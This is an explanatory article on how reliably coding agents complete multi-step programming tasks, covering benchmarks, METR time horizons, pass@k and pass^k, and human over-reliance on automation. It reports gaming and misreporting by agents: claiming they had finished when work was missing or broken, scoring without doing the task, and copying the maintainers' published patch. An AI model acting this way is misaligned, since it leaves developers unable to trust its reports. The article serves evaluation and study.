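# How reliably language models complete multi-step programming tasks, and how their reliability changes what users check

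## What is delegated to a coding agent and what reliability means

A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task in a loop, reading files, running commands and editing code. The model itself only produces text. When it writes a command, surrounding software called a harness runs the command and feeds the result back as new input. Examples include Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. People give coding agents multi-step tasks, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil later work.

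Two bodies of research are relevant to deciding when such delegation makes sense. Computer scientists measure how often agents succeed at set tasks. Human-factors researchers study how people work with machines, and long before language models could program, they were studying how operators supervise equipment that usually works.

### One job from start to finish

In an invented but ordinary case, customers of an online service with monthly subscriptions complain that when they switch plans mid-month, they pay for both. A developer opens a coding agent in the service's code folder, describes the complaint in a sentence, and asks the agent to find and fix the cause.

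The agent searches for files that mention plans and invoices, reads them, and runs the existing tests, small programs that each check one expected behaviour. They all pass, so evidently no test covers a mid-month switch. The agent finds a function in the invoice code that credits customers for the unused days of their old plan, and a condition that applies the credit only when they move to a more expensive plan. It changes the condition, adds a test for the missing case and reruns all the tests. Now a tax test fails because the tax calculation still uses the old total. The agent reads the error, edits a second file and reruns the tests, which pass. It ends with a short message saying that it fixed the double charge and added one test, and that all tests pass.

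Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides such a run into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, phases that blend into each other over what may be dozens of actions. The model chooses each step based on what the last one returned, so the order isn't fixed in advance. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the run ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of calling another tool. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says that, for an ordinary request, the model stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more information, so a run can end without any outside check that the bug is gone.

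The closing message is therefore weak evidence about the code. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript of a run, which includes everything the agent wrote, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. If a travel agent program reports that it booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The two could easily have differed in the billing case. Suppose the agent had decided early that the fault was in the page that prints the invoice. It would have corrected the printed total, written a test for it, passed the test and reported success, while the service kept charging cards twice. This is a silent failure, a wrong result that the agent presents as finished and correct. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers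 who use coding agents, and 41% said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

The developer has several chances to catch the mistake. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and proposes a plan without editing any source files. Anyone who knows where the service charges cards would notice the mistake in a plan to "correct the invoice page". In manual mode, the agent asks before each file edit and each shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The developer can also stop a run with a keypress or type a correction while it continues. Afterwards, she can read the diff (the line-by-line list of changes) or switch a test customer's plan and look at what reaches the payment provider. All of this is verification, which means whatever a user does to find out whether the agent's work is right.

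Most user approval of a coding agent's actions is optional. Interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code start in an automatic mode, where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. A developer who keeps that setting may approve nothing between typing the request and reading the agent's final message.

The diff also doesn't show everything an agent does. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo the changes, but Anthropic warns that this does not cover databases, deployments and other remote systems. If the agent had tested its theory by issuing real refunds through the live payment account, the money would be gone and the diff would not show the refunds. Wu and colleagues therefore treat code review and the approval of actions as separate checks. Their respondents' most common reason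 for stepping in during a run, at 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% had stepped in over a risky or destructive command.

### What changed from code completion

The tools of 2021 to 2023 gave people smaller pieces of code to judge than agents do. GitHub Copilot, the best known, ran on a version of Codex, a model introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). OpenAI later reused the name Codex for its agent. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes how Copilot worked in August 2022. When the programmer paused, Copilot showed a suggestion at the cursor, anything from a line to a whole function. The programmer could accept it with a key, browse up to three alternatives, or reject it by typing something else. The 21 programmers in the study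 dealt with 1,096 suggestions, about 52 each.

With Copilot, the developer would still have had to find the faulty condition behind the billing bug, work out what it should be and start typing the correction. Copilot might then have finished the line.

Programmers did not always inspect suggestions carefully before accepting them. They sometimes accepted a suggestion just to read it with normal colour highlighting, or accepted several lines in a row and judged them together. Mozannar and colleagues needed a separate category for code that programmers accepted intending to verify it later. Even so, the programmers had chosen each step and saw each piece next to the code it belonged to. An agent delivers a finished change, possibly across many files, based on decisions the developer did not make, such as where the fault lies and what counts as fixing it. The developer therefore has more to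 check each time they decide whether to accept code, and has to make that decision less often.

### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

Measuring reliability starts with a criterion for success. Chen and colleagues wrote 164 small programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted a generated function as correct if it passed its tests. Many tests of coding agents still work this way. The success rate, or pass@1, is the share of single attempts that meet the stated criterion, and it is only as good as the criterion: a fix to the invoice page would pass a test of the printed total. (Researchers also express success through task length, as a time horizon: the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate.)

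Language models choose their output partly at random, so the same request can yield a sound fix on Monday and a broken one on Tuesday. Testers therefore run each task several times. Say they run it *n* times and *c* of the runs succeed. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts at the same task succeeds is pass@k, which Chen and colleagues estimate as

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over tasks of } \left(1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right)$$

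The lower term counts the ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*, and the upper term counts the picks that contain only failures. The chance that all *k* attempts succeed is pass^k. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, proposed it for work where consistency matters, and estimate it as

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

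The numerator counts the picks that contain only successes. With *k* = 1, both formulas reduce to the plain success rate, *c*/*n* averaged over tasks. For a single task with seven successes in ten runs, there are 120 ways to pick three runs. One pick contains only failures and 35 contain only successes, so pass@3 is 99.2% and pass^3 is 29.2%.

A common shortcut for calculating pass^k is to raise the success rate to the power *k*. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) defines pass^k as (*c*/*n*)^*k* and, for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time at one task, gives about 97% for pass@3 and 34.3% for pass^3. Those figures are right if 70% is the agent's true rate on that task. If 70% is an estimate from a few runs, the shortcut is biased, which is why Chen and colleagues count combinations instead. The error can be far larger when the rate is an average over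 many different tasks.

Two hypothetical agents could both succeed half the time in different ways. A steady agent always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while a coin-flip agent has an even chance of solving any task on each attempt.

| | Steady agent | Coin-flip agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (pass@1) | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in three (pass@3) | 50% | 87.5% |
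| Three successes in three (pass^3) | 50% | 12.5% |

For the coin-flip agent, pass^3 is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. For the steady agent, it stays at 50%, because the agent always completes half the tasks and never completes the other half. Cubing the overall success rate gives 12.5% for both, which understates the steady agent by a factor of four. Anthropic's guide gives a rule of thumb that by ten attempts pass@k approaches 100% while pass^k falls to 0%. This roughly holds for the coin-flip agent, but it also fails for the steady agent, which scores 50% on both measures however many attempts it gets. Real agents tend to fall between the two. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate software tools, for example, the top-scoring model reached 87.6% on pass@3 and 58.8% on pass^3.

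A user should treat these two agents differently. Suppose the steady agent can reliably fix display bugs but nothing that touches payments. After a few weeks, the developer knows to hand over display bugs with a light check, fix payment bugs herself, and not rerun failed jobs. With the coin-flip agent, a past success on a task does not make the next attempt more likely to succeed, so she has to check every result. Rerunning a failed job does help, since three attempts will include at least one success 87.5% of the time, but only if she can tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues make this condition explicit by describing pass@k as the score of someone who picks the best attempt with the tests already in hand.

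Over three unrelated jobs drawn at random from a large pool, the steady agent and the coin-flip agent each get all three right 12.5% of the time. The steady agent's advantage is that users may be able to see its failures coming, but only if something visible marks the jobs it cannot do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that two agents can have the same average accuracy although one always fails on the same known tasks and the other fails at random. It measures consistency of outcome by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the success rate on each task. The steady agent scores 1 and the coin-flip agent scores 0. An agent that failed at everything would also score 1, so the measure is useful only next to a success rate. The paper's account of reliability also covers robustness to small changes in the instruction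 or the environment, whether an agent's stated confidence predicts its failures, and how much harm those failures do.

### Trust, reliance and too little checking

An agent's success rate is separate from how users respond to it, and people often use "trusting" an agent to mean both an attitude and a behaviour. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 research review, distinguishes trust, a user's expectation that the tool will do the job, from reliance, which is acting on the tool's output. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure, self-confidence and the effort of using the tool. A developer may doubt the agent's billing fix but still add it to the live code because a release is due within the hour. Another may be confident that the agent could rename a variable but do it by hand because typing the request would take longer. A survey that finds low trust in coding agents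 therefore does not establish that people check the agents' work.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the tool is on the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the tool's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Trust is more specific, in their account, when a person holds separate expectations for separate functions. A developer using the steady agent needs to trust it highly on display bugs and not at all on payments. If she trusted it equally on both, even at a level that matched its overall reliability, she would check its display fixes too much and its payment fixes too little.

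Research on automation has two further terms for ways supervision goes wrong. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. For example, after the agent has made forty fixes without a problem, the developer glances at the forty-first, which changes how the service charges cards, and approves it without running it. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, the developer starts reading the payment logs, which would show that the provider submitted the same charge twice after a timeout. The agent then reports that the plan-change code is to blame, and she accepts its explanation without finishing the logs.

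Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey observed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately. According to their review, complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Someone who answers email while a coding agent runs is in that situation.

Whether light checking is complacent depends on how often the work fails and how serious a failure is. A user can sensibly skip the diff when an agent changes wording, if those changes go wrong once in several hundred attempts and the errors take a minute to fix, but not when it changes how card payments are processed.

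The case for delegating a job like the billing fix therefore depends on how often the agent's work is right and whether people check it enough to catch its mistakes. The failure rate has to come first, because how much checking is enough depends on it.

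## How often agents finish programming tasks in controlled tests

Most published failure rates for coding agents come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. A typical coding benchmark gives the agent a repository (the folder that holds a project's code), an instruction, and an isolated computer to work on. When the agent stops or runs out of time, the testers run tests it has not seen, and it passes the task if its code passes them all. SWE-bench, the best-known example, uses real issues (bug reports and requests) from projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its tests were written by the projects' developers when they addressed those issues.

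### How one benchmark sets and scores its tasks

To build *LongCLI-Bench*, a benchmark of long programming tasks, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with 958 assignments from 108 computer science courses, plus 50 workflows from real research and engineering. They gave the assignments to OpenAI's Codex, inspected its solutions by hand, and discarded the assignments that Codex could already do or that they could not score consistently, which left 20 tasks. The average task involves 104 source files and more than 15,000 lines of code, and would take an expert over 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours).

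Each task had a requirement document that stated what the program must do and where the tests would look for it, including function names. Without those names, a correct program could fail because the tests called a function by a different one. A person then solved each task to confirm that it could be solved. The tests were based on the document alone, so they would not require that person's approach or repeat that person's mistakes.

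To pass a task, an agent must pass every test in two sets. Tests in the first set fail on the starting code and pass on the human solution, so they check whether the agent did what the document asked. Tests in the second set pass on both, so a failure means the agent broke something that used to work. The billing fix would need a new test for the mid-month switch in the first set, and the old tax test that failed after the first edit in the second.

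The best model that Feng and colleagues tried, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, passed in ten of 60 runs (16.7%), with three runs on each of 20 tasks. On most tasks, the agent stalled before completing 30% of the steps. Every model averaged above 98% on the tests of existing functions, but only 70% to 88% of runs, depending on the model, passed all of them. In the other runs, the agent broke at least one thing, usually a small one, that a user who tried only the new feature would not have seen. Letting the agent see the test results and try again helped a little, but a plan written by a person, or guidance along the way, helped considerably more.

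Feng and colleagues measured the 16.7% pass rate after removing the tasks that an agent could do, so it is not a general success rate for coding agents in early 2026. They report that Codex did well on most of the coursework they started with. A pass rate depends on the choice of tasks as much as on the agent, and many benchmark designers deliberately choose tasks that current models fail. A pass rate on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the pass rate on another.

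### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit, tries to put tasks on a common scale by recording how long each one takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a script that converts it. One eight-hour task is to write code for a graphics chip that makes a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

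METR first times professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. The original paper drew on more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. For some tasks, METR has no usable measurement and relies on an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29% in the later, 228-task version of the suite.

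Next, the agent attempts each task in six independent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the checks that follow. Software and staff look for runs in which the agent got the score without doing the task, and several reviewers decide whether to rescore them. They also check whether the text limit gave the agent enough room to finish.

METR then fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *p*(*t*) is the agent's chance of success, the curve is

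$$\log\left(\frac{p(t)}{1 - p(t)}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. A more capable agent has a higher α. The log-odds fall by the slope β each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is 2^(α/β). METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizon. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed METR's 50% and 80% horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes.

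A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a person. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster. METR does not count a string of small tasks as a long one. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. It wants to measure work more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that only someone who remembers the previous repairs can understand.

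The 50% figure could describe an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks or one that has an even chance at each. In METR's data, GPT-5 falls between the two. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. One success on a task of this length is therefore some evidence that the agent could do it again. If GPT-5 had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, then after solving a task once, it would succeed on the next attempt five times in six.

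### From 50 minutes to a working week

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues measured a time horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models. They found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. GPT-5 passed two hours that August. By the end of the year, METR had measured 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a figure that one of the method's inventors explains in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

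This was faster than people close to the work expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast was much too conservative. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, also did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails, and it was running out of them. The human times were also least reliable for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) released the current version of the suite, it said it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

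Outside analysts have tested how much the results depend on such choices. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. Nguyen and Fithian questioned the straight line in METR's formula. They found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. They don't dispute the exponential growth. The growth rate seems solid, but a user deciding whether to give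 an agent a four-hour job needs to know the current horizon, and that estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

Since the spring, METR has had trouble finding tasks hard enough to measure the limits of new models. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its ability. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. It also occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it chose poorly among measures of success. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) described its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, as a substantial step above the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based that judgement mainly on one task,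 which involved speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements using much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relaying a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubled every seven months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the 50-minute figure from 2025.

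METR also added tasks that software cannot score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, where models a year earlier were clearly below it. Models probably do worse on tasks like these because developers train them heavily on mathematics and code, where a program can check each answer and reward the right ones. Developers cannot easily train models this way to choose a research direction.

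Neither of these is a programming task, and there are only a few tasks like them, so they aren't enough to estimate how much worse agents do when a job needs judgement. But programming jobs involve similar decisions. In the billing case, someone has to decide whether to refund customers who were charged twice last month, and no test in the repository covers that decision.

### Rankings of the newest models

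Benchmarks now stop being useful within months of their release. Feng and colleagues compared their tasks with version 2 of Terminal-Bench, a set of jobs that an agent does by typing commands. When OpenAI later announced its new model in *GPT-6 Astra*, it reported results on version 4.0 and described the model as the state of the art in software engineering.

The research group Epoch AI reached a different ranking by combining many benchmarks into a single index. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra 164 points on the software part of the index and Claude Fable 5.1 167 points. The difference is small, so the disagreement between rankings matters little to someone choosing between the two. Such an index is useful for ranking models that nobody has tested on the same tasks, but its points have no unit, so a user cannot convert a score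 of 167 into a chance that the next job will fail. METR's scale, though uncertain, has the advantage of allowing that conversion.

### Code that passes the tests and code that a project would accept

All of these scores depend on tests or other automatic scoring, but developers usually want more from a finished change than a passing score. In August 2025, METR studied this difference using 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' maintainers, who look after the code and decide what goes into it, had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues without seeing the maintainers' tests. Its work passed those tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

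METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's patches (proposed sets of changes) to judge whether the project could merge them into its main code without substantial extra work. Eleven had failed the maintainers' tests and four had passed, but none was ready to merge. The researchers sorted the problems as follows, and a patch could have more than one.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
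|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The two columns are similar except in the first row. Passing the tests was some evidence that the code worked but almost no evidence about the qualities in the other rows, although the second column has only four patches, so each one counts for 25 percentage points. In the first row, one patch passed every test but still got the main function wrong. If the agent had reported that patch as finished, it would have been a silent failure that even the maintainers' own tests did not catch.

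The researchers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the agent's patches acceptable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole job. By this estimate, the patches that passed were a useful start, but someone who merged them because they passed would have skipped necessary work. METR describes the estimates as rough, and the people who made them were not the projects' own maintainers.

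There are good reasons not to generalize "none of 15" to all coding agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is nearly two years old, and METR ran it in a basic harness with few of the tools that commercial agents have. The two projects have hundreds of contributors and need strict rules about documentation and style. Someone who wants a script to rename a folder of photographs doesn't need such rules, and three of the four patches that passed would have met that person's standards.

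Later evidence from SWE-bench is similar but less extreme. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench because the code was poor and broke the project's conventions. The summary doesn't break the figure down by model, so it deserves less weight than METR's own account of the 2025 study. In August 2025, the best models passed 70% to 75% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used selection from the benchmark. If maintainers would also have rejected half of those patches, fewer than 40% of the tasks would have had a patch that a project could use.

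Another weakness of SWE-bench is that its issues, and the patches that resolved them, are public on GitHub, where developers of language models collect training data. A model may therefore have seen the answer before the test. Feng and colleagues avoided GitHub for this reason and changed the names and background stories in their coursework tasks. An agent with internet access can also look the answer up. In METR's 2025 study, the agent found the maintainers' own patch on GitHub in several runs, which the researchers had to exclude. These answers aren't available for a user's private code, so a score that benefits from them overstates how well the agent will perform on that code.

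In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its benchmark index. Epoch's work is largely research, so the result may not carry over to programming.

### Applying a score to one job

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people who have never seen the code. When Kwa and colleagues gave a small set of METR's own issues to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Suppose the developer with the billing bug thinks she could fix it in 20 minutes, and wants to know how likely an agent is to fix it. On METR's scale, her task could be anywhere from 1 hour 40 minutes to six hours long.

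GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes is inside that range, so she could not have said whether GPT-5 was more likely to succeed than fail. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is far above the range, so she can expect better than even odds. But those odds could be 60% or 98%, which would call for different amounts of checking. METR does not publish a horizon for 99% success, the level at which she might reasonably stop checking. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of faulty tasks could distort the result.

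The billing job also differs from METR's tasks in ways that probably make an agent less likely to finish it. METR's tasks are self-contained, with precise instructions and a definite test of success. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel, whether resources were limited and whether the environment changed during the work. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, although they improved at a similar pace on both. The billing job, which starts from a developer's one-sentence complaint about double charges, is messier than most of METR's tasks. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite.

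She could get a more relevant figure by copying the design of METR's 2025 study on her own code. She would take issues her team has already resolved, restore the code to its earlier state, keep the solutions out of the agent's reach, and have someone who knows the code judge the results. This would test the agent on her team's usual work and against its own standards, which no public benchmark does. With few issues, though, the result would be imprecise. METR used 18, which gave a margin of 19 percentage points in each direction. Even 20 successes out of 20 would be weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails 14% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of achieving that.

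## Why success falls with task length and varies between runs

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 95% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the job. If the steps are independent, the agent completes a 20-step job with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. The same arithmetic gives the number of steps *n* at which the chance of success falls to a chosen rate *s*, where *p* is the chance of getting one step right:

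$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Small gains in per-step reliability greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Two agents that succeed on 99% and 99.9% of steps would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the first has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row and the second has an even chance of completing 693.

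### Constant risk and half-lives

Nobody can say how many steps the billing fix has. Reading a file could count as one, and so could each line the agent writes. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, avoids the problem by using METR's scale of human time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of work, counted in the minutes a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

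$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where *h* is the 50% horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive element: the chance of success halves with every additional *h* of work. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has one chance in four of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate *s* as *h* × ln *s* / ln 0.5. An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours and a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. At the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026, the delay would be about 22 months.

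### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

The half-life formula predicts that an agent's 50% horizon is 3.1 times its 80% horizon. GPT-5's horizons in 2025 were 2 hours 17 minutes and about 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the conference version of METR's first time-horizon paper, puts the ratio for other models between four and six, also above the prediction. The formula can therefore lead people who delegate short tasks to expect too few failures. On a 25-minute task, it gives GPT-5 an 88% chance of success, while METR's curve gives it 80%.

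Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length can produce this pattern. Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 30 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 minutes | 98% | 62% | 80% |
| 3 hours 38 minutes | 92% | 8% | 50% |
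| 12 hours | 76% | 0% | 38% |

The 50% horizon is now 5.2 times the 80% horizon, close to GPT-5's ratio. The average success rate drops quickly at first because the agent soon starts failing the hard tasks. By the 50% horizon it fails nearly all of them, so further drops come mostly from the easy tasks, which it starts failing more slowly. Although the risk per minute on each task stays constant, the average is still 38% at 12 hours, compared with the 10% predicted by the half-life formula with the same 50% horizon.

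Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote, but later came to favour a different explanation. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a formula that has one more parameter, *k*:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

When *k* is 1, this is the half-life formula. When *k* is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates for agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that the constant-risk hypothesis was probably wrong. The change makes a large difference at high success rates, even for agents with the same 50% horizon of 10 hours:

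| Required success rate | Horizon at constant risk | Horizon with *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's. Ord reports that their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20, and calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain". A developer who needs 99% reliability therefore can't use any of these curves to determine how long a task can be.

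Hamilton's estimates also don't establish that the risk falls within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a suitable mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve whether the risk within each task falls, stays constant or rises. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these cases. If tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, an agent's runs on the same task should tend to have the same outcome. As Zhao notes, Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of runs in METR's data, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs.

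When Zhao used METR's repeated runs to allow for differences in difficulty, the evidence for falling risk disappeared. Among the strongest models, the risk seemed to rise for all five in METR's older data and for three of the five that Zhao could analyse in the same way in the newer data. These estimates assume, among other things, that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task.

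Zhao tested a version of that last assumption on chains of small calculations, in which each result feeds into the next. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. The short version of each chain was the first half of the long one. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more followed. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when tested at 48 and 96 steps. In both models, the biggest cause of the drop was the longer list of numbers in the request. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct halfway result and asked for the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of a short chain.

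The small models in these tests did arithmetic exercises and did not run commands or edit files. If coding agents behave similarly, splitting a long job into shorter requests would make each part easier as well as shorter. The developer would have to check the work at each break, because in Zhao's test the second half started from a result known to be right.

### Repairing mistakes and repeating them

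All of these formulas leave out how an agent responds to a mistake. In the billing job, the agent broke the tax calculation, saw the test fail and fixed it. Suppose an agent gets 95% of steps right and repairs four out of five of its mistakes. Then only 1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%.

Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers read 31 failed runs by an early GPT-4 model and 32 runs by a newer one. The newer model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while the older one tended to repeat the action that had failed. Agents still struggled in settings without clear feedback. The tax error was easy to repair because a test exposed it within seconds. Without that test, the agent would probably have carried on and left the error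 in place.

In 2025, Ord took the good fit of the half-life formula as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. A constant risk of failure would predict less than 1% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. Ord considered that people might correct themselves better, but also that the graph combined people of different ability, which would flatten the curve just as a mixture of tasks does. A success curve therefore can't show how well anyone recovers, which has to be tested with an experiment that follows individual steps.

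In an experiment, Sinha and colleagues found that a model's mistakes can lead it to make more. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the number, add it to a running total and report the new total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

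The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Even with a fully correct history, most models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the decline was partly due to the length of the conversation. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history grew. Each turn was scored by whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, so these were new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward. Very large models stayed accurate in long conversations with a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Earlier errors probably lead to new ones because language models learn to produce plausible continuations of a text, and another wrong sum is a plausible continuation of a text full of them.

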